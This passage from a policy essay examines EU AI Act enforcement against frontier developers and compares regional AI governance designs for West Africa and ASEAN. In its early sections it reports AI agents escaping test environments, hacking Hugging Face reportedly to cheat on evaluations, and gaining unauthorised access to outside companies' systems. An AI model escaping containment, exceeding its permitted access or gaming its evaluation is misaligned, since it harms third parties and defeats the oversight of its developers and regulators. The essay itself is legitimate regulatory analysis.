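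The Office may also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, and a scientific panel can alert it to risks. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other companies' models.

Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, thinks the Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks the political backing, resources and technical expertise to act immediately. The EU partly conceded this in the 2026 amendment, which entitles the Office to adequate resources and calls in its preamble for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. But the amendment gives no figures and leaves funding to the EU's ordinary budget process.

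The Commission also can't charge AI companies an annual supervision fee, as it does with large platforms. Under the amendment, the Office can recover its costs from companies that break the rules on certain AI systems. It can't bill a company for monitoring that finds nothing wrong, so its budget has to cover that work.

### What the Office has done since August

On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their Article 55 duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models, calls the Office's earlier approach very cooperative and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to have their documents ready.

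By then, AI agents had already escaped from tests at two leading companies. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment, used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Stan reports that they did this to cheat on their evaluation. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. In September, Google reported that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

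Incident reporting, which seems the easiest of the four duties, has already failed at least once. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI never sent the report the Act required. The Office could not fine anyone in May, so its ability to punish the omission may depend on whether the failure continued after 2 August. Benifei complained that the EU learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

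Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded to critics on 11 September, telling reporters that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over some documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, Constantin (2026) reported in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. In a speech to the Act's scientific panel that month, EU technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that the Office's first requests asked companies whether they run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

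On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Four months after it gained its powers, the AI Office had not publicly opened a formal case against a frontier developer or imposed a fine. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, says information requests are a necessary first step but cannot enforce the Act by themselves. The pace is normal for the Commission, which opened its first Digital Services Act case about four months after duties began for the first large platforms.

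The Commission seems to be preparing for long cases. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that, under draft rules from October, the Office would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart the clock, up to a limit of ten years. Long time limits help a small team keep a case open, and the prospect of a fine may deter other companies. But they do little about the model that caused the problem. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out that a provider can tell the regulator it has shut down one model and moved to another.

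### Does the Act cover models in testing?

More staff would not settle the hardest legal question, which is whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised this question in October. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both companies' agents escaped during testing, so some lawyers think the incidents fall outside the Act.

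The Commission disagrees. It told Soares that a provider's duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the large pre-training run. People familiar with the cases told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees a deeper difficulty. The Act is product legislation, built around placing a product on the market and putting it into service. Neither has happened to an unreleased model that breaks into someone else's servers. However, the exemption in Article 2 does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and an agent inside Hugging Face's live systems was in real-world conditions. The counterargument is that this exception probably means tests that a company chooses to run in the real world.

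The answer may also depend on which models escaped. Stan describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship. If it was already on sale in the EU, an exemption for work before release would be a weak defence. Cornelißen cites a report by the German news site heise that the Commission has declined to discuss which versions are available in the EU.

Even if the Commission won on this point, its remedies would still fit released products better. It can take a model off the EU market, but that does not affect a model the developer uses only internally. Pandit suggests that the regulators spell out what safeguards they could require instead, such as cutting a model off from the internet until the developer fixes the problem.

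### The national authorities

National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act. These provisions ban some practices, such as social scoring, and require companies to label deepfakes and tell people when they are talking to a machine. They also set detailed rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a summary of the law, gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. Harm from such systems falls mostly on people in the country that uses them, so leaving enforcement to national authorities follows Oates's reasoning about local choice.

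EU member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and give the Commission a single point of contact. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), citing a European Parliament briefing, reports that only eight of the 27 had notified a contact point by March 2026. The other 19 therefore missed that part of the deadline by seven months or more. Some of them may have chosen authorities without notifying a contact point, so the number without a supervisor may be lower.

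| | Frontier models | Most other AI under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | AI Office alone | National authorities, with some exceptions |
| When the duties apply | Since August 2025 | Bans since February 2025, most transparency rules since August 2026, high-risk rules from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Readiness | Full powers since August 2026, and 36 evaluation staff shortly before | 8 of 27 states had notified a contact point by March 2026 |
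| Technical standards | None requested by October 2026 | One published by October 2026 |

Even Denmark, a rich and usually punctual state, had not settled which authorities would supervise the transparency rules when they began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026). The previous government had introduced a bill, but it lapsed with the March election, and the ministry expected to reintroduce it in the next parliamentary year. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, said that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The Confederation of Danish Industry was also unhappy, because companies can't put off compliance and want an authority that can advise them.

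An election similarly delayed Spain's NIS2 law. The AI Act needs no transposition, so its transparency rules bind Danish companies whether or not parliament acts. But Denmark still needed a national law to appoint the supervisor its ministry preferred. The AI Office could send its first requests to providers without waiting for any national parliament to act.

### The amendment of 2026

The EU responded to the missing authorities and standards by postponing part of the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

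The signed text of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is dated 8 July, as is the version in the Official Journal. It records that Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The European Parliament's timeline says the EU adopted it on 29 May, which is almost certainly a mistake. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later. The high-risk rules would otherwise have started to apply on 2 August.

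The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The preamble attributes the delay to late standards and guidance and the late appointment of national authorities. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies to deliver the high-risk standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first finished standard, on quality management, appeared only in October 2026.

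A regulation can also be late. The AI Act's first group of high-risk rules slipped by sixteen months, nearly as long as the NIS2 delay for which the Commission took four governments to court. A directive takes effect late in some states and on time in others, while the AI Act's rules will be late everywhere, including in the states that had their authorities ready.

The sixteen-month postponement also means that more high-risk systems may never have to meet the rules. A company that puts such a system on the market before the rules apply can generally keep selling the same type and model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design.

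Other critics think the EU changed too little. Vera Lúcia Raposo, a law professor, argues that the Act overregulates AI and is too demanding on high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says they only give Brussels more time. The legislators say in the preamble that they wanted to make the rules easier to follow without lowering protection. Raposo is right that most of the high-risk duties remain and that companies will eventually have to meet them. The criticism is weaker for frontier models, because the EU did not postpone the four duties, which fall on a small number of rich companies.

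### More work for the AI Office

The amendment also moves two groups of AI systems from national supervision to the AI Office. The first is systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that run on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. A start-up's hiring tool that runs on an OpenAI model stays with a national authority. The second is AI systems in the largest online platforms and search engines, where the Commission already enforces the Digital Services Act. National authorities keep some sensitive uses in the first group, including critical infrastructure, policing, border control and the courts. They also continue to supervise most organizations that only use these systems.

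This spares providers from dealing with 27 authorities and lets one body examine both a model and the product built on it. It also gives a small office more work. The Office now receives reports of serious incidents involving high-risk systems in these two groups and must pass them to the authority in the provider's home state. If a national authority suspects that a provider has broken the rules, it can ask the Office to step in, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. The GDPR, by contrast, lets a national authority take urgent measures on its own territory.

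The Office has some stronger powers over these systems than over general-purpose models. For the systems, it can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question staff and seal rooms. For the models, the 2024 Act provides for document requests, evaluations and orders, but not for such visits. The Office can enter only premises in the EU, however, and most frontier developers do their main research elsewhere.

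Even a central enforcer needs national authorities to carry out inspections. If a company obstructs an inspection, the authority of the state concerned must help, with the police if necessary. If national law requires a judge's permission, the Office must apply to a national court. A surprise inspection of a developer in Dublin would therefore depend partly on Irish officials.

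## Which design suits a bloc whose members differ widely in capacity?

The EU could put one office in charge of frontier AI developers because it has the money to staff the office and a market that developers want to sell in. Blocs in Africa and South-East Asia have less of both, and the gaps between their richest and poorest members are wider. ECOWAS, OHADA, the African Union and ASEAN have no binding AI law yet, so their governments can still choose a design.

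### Strategies and guidelines, but no law

The members of ECOWAS and OHADA also belong to the African Union (AU). Under the AU's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), AU officials are to draft model laws that states can adapt, and each state is to write and carry out its own national strategy. The continental strategy puts no duties on companies. The AU also wants a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, and a regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that plan to build large new AI systems. It set aside 2025 and 2026 to create such bodies and raise money, and plans a review in 2027 and the core projects from 2028.

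ECOWAS is further behind on AI than on data protection. A conference it held in Lagos in January 2026 resolved to develop a regional AI governance framework, according to PRNigeria's *ECOWAS Adopts Digital Roadmap* (2026). The speaker of the ECOWAS parliament has called for a strong legal framework, as The Standard's *West Africa's AI future* reports. But the digital texts ECOWAS announced in July 2026 cover subjects including personal data, roaming and cybersecurity, and none is about AI. In October, a seminar organized by the bloc's statistics directorate recommended a regional data governance framework before any expansion of AI applications (ECOWAS's *Defining a Strategic Roadmap to Modernise Regional Data Governance*).

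At a summit in Benin, ministers from West and Central Africa adopted the World Bank's *Cotonou Declaration* (2025), in which they promise harmonized AI frameworks and three working regional centres of excellence in AI by 2028.

In July 2026, six French-speaking countries (Benin, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Mali and Senegal) produced more specific shared guidelines, with seven principles, such as transparency and digital sovereignty, and five areas of work, such as training and data governance. It is not entirely clear who adopted them. AI4D's *Six French-speaking African countries adopt a common framework* credits the six governments with the adoption, but attributes the work to researchers, technical experts and directors-general of digital ministries. Whitehead (2026), in *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*, reports that Niyel, an advocacy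 organization, led the initiative and announced the result alongside a UN meeting on AI.

The guidelines are almost certainly not binding. Senegal's *Guidelines for ethical, inclusive and responsible artificial intelligence in French-speaking Africa* (2026), a submission to the UN's telecommunications agency, calls them a "governance reference framework", and AI4D presents them as a foundation for later strategies and laws. Members of parliament from Benin, Burkina Faso and Senegal met in Dakar that September to compare their national laws with the regional frameworks. One Senegalese committee chairman told them, "We must understand before legislating," according to allAfrica's *Dakar* (2026).

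All six countries belong to OHADA, but Burkina Faso and Mali have left ECOWAS, so an ECOWAS law would not reach the whole group. The international organization of French-speaking countries has since started its own work, which *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum* (Whitehead, 2026) describes as a fourth AI rulebook for francophone Africa. If a ministry in Dakar can spare two people for AI, they could spend most of their time in meetings about frameworks.

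ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states, has members as different as Singapore and Laos and usually decides by consensus. Its digital ministers published a guide on AI governance and ethics in 2024 and extended it to generative AI in 2025. The voluntary guide offers companies and governments common principles and examples of good practice, and each state decides whether to legislate. Vietnam, for example, passed its own AI law in December 2025. ASEAN's approach is looser than minimum harmonization because it does not require member states to act.

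Measures of African countries' capacity to regulate AI are discouraging. The Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares 135 countries and jurisdictions (Camara, 2026, *Gouvernance de l'IA en Afrique de l'Ouest*), found no legal framework behind 79.5 percent of its indicators for Africa. Le360's *Africa's AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns* (2026) adds that the main obstacles now are limited institutional capacity, skills and infrastructure. Officials from 12 African countries gave a similar account at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* reports that most countries already have data protection, telecommunications or other regulators whose work touches AI, but that these regulators have little technical ability to assess AI risks.

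### Could OHADA legislate on AI?

Even if OHADA's ministers voted unanimously to add AI to the treaty's list of subjects, the AI rules would still have to fit the treaty's purpose of harmonizing business law. A rule requiring companies that sell AI models to test them or report incidents would probably fit. Rules on how the police or a welfare office may use AI would be much harder to defend as business law.

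The ministers can move quickly when they agree. The preamble to the mediation act (OHADA (2017)) cites a decision on OHADA's work programme from 30 March 2017, and the act was in OHADA's official journal by 15 December. But mediation was a modest addition for an organization of business lawyers, and listing a subject does not guarantee a law. FindLaw's *The OHADA Treaty*, an overview from the organization's early years, lists labour law among the next subjects for a uniform act, but OHADA still had no such act two decades after the treaty.

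The larger obstacle is enforcement. OHADA has a council, a secretariat, a court and a training school for judges, but no body that inspects companies. OHADA provisions that needed equipment or national offices mostly stalled, and AI safety duties need both. An AI act could therefore become law in 17 states within months with nobody to enforce it.

ECOWAS has the wider mandate and already runs a regional electricity regulator. In March 2026 its ministers also discussed a regional centre to coordinate cybersecurity (ECOWAS (2026)), and in July the heads of state approved a coordination mechanism. An AI safety team would fit well there, because the two fields need people with similar skills.

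### How many specialists make a team?

The case for pooling staff depends on how many people a task needs. All the numbers in this example are illustrative.

Suppose a bloc has ten member states. Two can each pay for 12 AI specialists and the other eight can each pay for 2, so the bloc has 40 in total. If evaluating a frontier model takes a team of 20, including experts in cyberattacks, biology and running large experiments, no state can field a team alone. By pooling their specialists, the ten states can field two teams.

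The result changes with the size of the team.

| People needed for one team | Teams if each state works alone | Teams if all ten states pool |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 4 | 8 |
| 10 | 2 | 4 |
| 20 | 0 | 2 |

A bloc can pool some tasks and leave others to national offices. Pooling matters most for evaluating models. It adds nothing to work that two people can do, such as receiving incident reports, talking to a hospital whose AI system has failed, or taking complaints in a local language. National offices can do that work, and they know the country better.

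The two richer states have 24 specialists between them, enough to form one team of 20 on their own. A second team requires all eight of the other states to join, because with only seven the total is 38, two short of the 40 needed. This suits a bloc that wants to start small, but it also means that most of the poorer states would add little to the number of teams.

This also depends on governments sending the specialists they promised. If they send nine tenths, the total falls to 36 and the bloc can complete only one team. It can still complete that team if they send at least half. Several West African governments already owe ECOWAS money from the import levy, so planning for a shortfall there would be sensible.

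Forty people is probably optimistic, since the EU's AI Office had 36 in its evaluation unit just before its powers began. A team also needs computing power and access to the models. By the AU's count, Africa has 1.8 percent of the world's large data centres, though more than a sixth of the world's people live there. A bloc could rent computing power abroad, but it would have to pay in foreign currency.

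### Five ways to divide the work

A bloc could combine common rules with enforcement in at least five ways. The table gives a rough judgement of each.

| Design | Entry into force | Expertise | Leverage over foreign developers | Room for stricter national rules | Political acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform act, enforced nationally | Fast once the states agree | Thin in most states | Weak, because each state acts alone | None, unless the act allows it | Needs unanimity in OHADA, but no new agency |
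| Floor with national laws | Slow and uneven | Thin in most states | Weak, because each state acts alone | Yes | High |
| Uniform duties, one regional enforcer | Fast for the duties, slower for the enforcer | The best the region can assemble | Stronger, but still limited | Only if the text allows it | Low, because states give up money and control |
| Uniform duties, begun by the states that are ready | Fast for a few states, uncertain for the rest | Good if the larger states start | Moderate | Only if the text allows it | Fairly high |
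| Reliance on evaluations from abroad | Fast | Borrowed | Borrowed | Few, because the state can't check much itself | Cheap, but makes the region dependent |

OHADA offers a precedent for a uniform act that 17 national authorities enforce. The text would take effect on time, but most authorities would have no staff able to assess the quality of a developer's tests. The design's main attraction is that companies would face the same duty everywhere, and a judge could apply the text in a damages case even where the national authority did nothing.

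Minimum harmonization, in which each state passes its own law, gives every parliament a say and lets a state such as Nigeria set stricter rules. That freedom is of limited use for frontier models, because a stricter rule matters only if the country can make a foreign company follow it, and a country with a dozen specialists will struggle to do that. Minimum harmonization makes more sense for local uses of AI, such as a government system that decides who gets a benefit, because the national authority has power over the office that uses the system.

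A single regional enforcer would have the most expertise, as the staffing example suggests, and probably the most leverage. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) notes that EU laws affect companies abroad because access to the EU market is valuable. Hundreds of millions of people live in ECOWAS states, but they spend far less on AI products than Europeans do. The OECD lists only two levers over systems that companies run from abroad, taxes on local revenue and conditions for market entry, and calls such levers limited. A single enforcer could at least set a common entry condition for the whole region instead of leaving each government to bargain alone.

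A regional AI agency would be the hardest design to get governments to accept and pay for. They would have to agree on where it sits, who leads it and who can overrule it. They would also have to fund it every year. The October seminar asked the ECOWAS Commission to give its statistics directorate more money so that it would depend less on development partners, and an AI agency would start with the same problem. If donors funded it, the agency might shrink whenever their priorities changed. The OECD already names declining aid as a constraint on AI policy in Africa.

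#### Starting with the states that are ready

ECOWAS has adopted this approach for its planned single currency, the eco. In July 2026 its heads of state decided to launch the eco in 2027 with the countries that meet the economic criteria and are ready to take part. The others are to get support so they can join later.

This plan is unproven. The bloc has postponed the currency several times over more than two decades, and central bank governors have yet to settle important questions. By July, only one of the presidents on the currency task force was still in office. The heads of state admitted Guinea to the task force and ordered the group to meet before December. But a currency is a much larger undertaking than an AI safety team, which two or three states could start with a modest agreement and a building.

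Nigeria, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal are the West African states most likely to start first. Camara reports in *Indice mondial sur l'IA responsable* that they lead the 2026 index. They are also on the OECD's list of countries with a national AI strategy, along with Benin and Ghana. The other seven ECOWAS members are not on the list, though Togo is preparing a strategy. But a strategy is weak evidence of readiness, so it would be better to require a state to have an authority with a budget, its own staff and the legal power to demand documents.

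OHADA could not easily start this way, since a uniform act applies in every member state. But its ministers could write later starting dates into the act for duties that need a national authority. A bloc can also phase in duties instead of states. Developers could report incidents from the first year and hand over test results from the third, once the regional team exists. The ozone treaty similarly gave developing countries ten extra years to cut most of the chemicals it covered.

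The drawback is that people in the states that wait get less protection. They would still benefit whenever the first states found a flaw and the developer fixed it everywhere. But thieves can target the least secure copy of a frontier model, so a state would need to meet the security duty before it hosted one.

#### Relying on other people's tests

A small country could also accept evaluations from better-equipped authorities, such as the EU's AI Office or the British government's AI Security Institute. Medicines regulators in many poorer countries already approve drugs based largely on reviews by the World Health Organization or a richer country's agency. An AI law could similarly let a developer sell a frontier model in the bloc if a listed authority had evaluated it and found no serious unresolved problem.

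The first difficulty is getting the information, because developers' reports to the AI Office are mostly confidential. The AI Act lets the Commission share them with regulators outside the EU only under an agreement that protects them. One agreement with ECOWAS would be easier to negotiate than twelve with its member states, which is another reason to pool.

Foreign authorities also test for the risks that worry them. allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), an article by the technology law scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, says that automated content moderation performs poorly in African languages. The OECD finds these languages badly underrepresented in the training data of most commercial systems. A safeguard that refuses a dangerous request in English may therefore work less well in Hausa or Wolof, and a tester in London might never check those languages. A regional team could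 test for this better than anyone else, and foreign authorities would have a reason to share their own results in exchange for its findings.

If the AI Office is slow to act against a developer, or if political pressure makes it lenient, the countries that rely on it will be slow or lenient too.

Yilma and Mutung'u warn against copying EU law into countries with thin institutions. Kenya's and Ethiopia's draft AI laws both follow the EU's approach of sorting systems by risk. Borrowing test results takes less local capacity than borrowing a statute, which local officials must carry out.

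For frontier models, the most workable design is probably a combination of a few uniform duties, a regional team that two or three states start, and foreign evaluations for the risks the team can't yet test. Minimum harmonization suits local uses of AI better. If a bloc tried to build a full regional agency with all its members at once, it could wait a long time for the last government to pay.

### How quickly can a bloc change its rules?

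Any text on frontier AI will need revision, and the three blocs have very different records.

| Text | First version | Next version or major amendment | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHADA's debt recovery act | In force in 1998 | Adopted in October 2023 | About 25 years |
| ECOWAS's data protection act | Adopted in 2010 | Adopted in July 2026 | 16 years |
| OHADA's collateral act (secured transactions) | In force in January 1998 | In force in May 2011 | About 13 years |
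| EU AI Act | In force in August 2024 | In force in July 2026 | Just under 2 years |

The gap between versions of a law includes time when nobody was revising it. Contract and collateral law can work for a decade without changes, so nobody would expect OHADA to rewrite it every two years. ECOWAS took 21 months to revise its data protection act, counting from the start of the consultation. The European Commission proposed the AI Act amendment on 19 November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, and the amendment took effect about eight months later. ECOWAS's revision therefore took longer than the EU's, but most of the 16 years between its versions passed before the revision started.

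The EU also had a reason to hurry, because it wanted to postpone the high-risk rules before they began to apply. Being able to amend a law quickly also makes it easier to weaken, though Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that this amendment banned more uses of AI as well.

Unanimity makes every change harder. Suppose each of OHADA's 17 states has a 10 percent chance of objecting to an amendment, regardless of what the others do. All 17 would agree only about 17 percent of the time. With the same odds, ECOWAS's 12 members would reach a two-thirds majority, which takes eight votes, more than 99 percent of the time. Real governments bargain, so OHADA's members would agree more often than this, but a government that holds out can demand a weaker text in return for its vote. A single state can also keep a bad rule in force.

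In return, no state is bound by a uniform act it voted against, which may be why governments accept such a strong instrument.

A bloc can avoid many amendments by keeping technical details out of the main law, as the EU does with the AI Act's code of practice and computing threshold. Experts can revise the code without a vote in parliament, and the Commission can adjust the threshold.

The compute threshold shows why the speed of amendment matters. As an illustration, if developers needed half as much computing power each year to reach the same capability, a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to a quarter of that after two years to keep covering the same kind of model. If ministers took 13 years to change it, as they did with the collateral act, it would have to fall more than 8,000-fold.

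OHADA might be able to copy this arrangement. Its ministers need unanimity only for uniform acts and decide other matters by majority, according to FindLaw, so an act could state the duties and leave the threshold to a separate council decision. It is unclear whether the treaty allows this, but OHADA's court gives an opinion on every draft act before the ministers vote, so they could find out early.

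Writing a code takes experts, so a bloc with few of them will be tempted to adopt the EU's. If the bloc's law refers to the EU code "as amended", the EU can change the bloc's rules. If it refers to the 2025 version, the rules will soon be out of date. A regional body could instead keep a list of codes it accepts and remove one by majority vote.

### Objections

Some governments will object that these arrangements reduce their sovereignty. A regional enforcer could order a company to withdraw a product that one member's government wanted to keep, or refuse to act when a government wanted it to. But a small state would lose less sovereignty than it seems, because alone it has little power over a foreign developer. Relying on foreign evaluations arguably reduces sovereignty more than a regional team would, since ECOWAS states have a vote in ECOWAS but not in the EU. The bloc could also let a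 national authority take urgent measures on its own territory for a few months, as the EU does for data protection.

A government could also leave the bloc, and the regional enforcer would then lose its authority there. Three members have left ECOWAS, so the rest have good reason to want the duties in national law as well.

West Africa has no frontier developers. The AU's strategy says that Africa invests very little in AI research and hardly features in leading journals or patents. Its planned ethics board, which would review applications to build large systems, might therefore not receive one for a long time. Rules that depend on where a model is developed would be nearly useless in West Africa. The EU's rules depend instead on where the model is sold, and the law firm Cooley describes the AI Act as applying globally to companies that put AI on the EU market. People in Accra use the same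 models as people in Paris and can be harmed by the same failures.

But the objection does mean that fewer duties would be useful. A duty to protect a model from theft would apply to almost nobody until someone keeps a frontier model in a local data centre. Incident reports and tests in local languages would be useful now.

A company might respond by leaving the market. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a developer makes a profit of €1 million a year across the region. If twelve authorities each require a separate €150,000 report, compliance costs €1.8 million and the developer does better by leaving. If one regional report is enough, it pays €150,000 and stays. It would pay even less if regulators accepted the documents it has already written for the AI Office.

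The risk that a developer will withdraw its product is an argument for keeping duties light and common across the bloc, and a weaker argument against having any. The developer may also leave for other reasons, and the users who lose access would include schools and clinics that depend on the product. For models that anyone can download, a developer's threat to withdraw and a regulator's order to withdraw both have little effect.

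The hardest objection to answer concerns staff. The OECD concludes that, where regulators lack capacity, enforcing existing laws better may do more good than creating new institutions. Yilma and Mutung'u ask whether the continent needs another layer of digital law while many countries with data protection laws have no working authority to enforce them. Delegates in Lagos also worried about skilled technology workers leaving the region. A regional agency could worsen the shortage in national offices, because it would probably pay better and hire away their few specialists.

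In the staffing example, the eight poorer states would give up all 16 of their specialists to create a second evaluation team. Those 16 people might be the only ones able to run a data protection authority or help a hospital recover from a cyberattack. The bloc could instead leave them in their current jobs and use regional funds to pay the two richer states to form the first team and share its findings with everyone. The poorer states would only have to name a contact point. They would have less say over which models the team tests, and the richer states might tire of doing the work, but no country would have to take specialists from an office that needs them.
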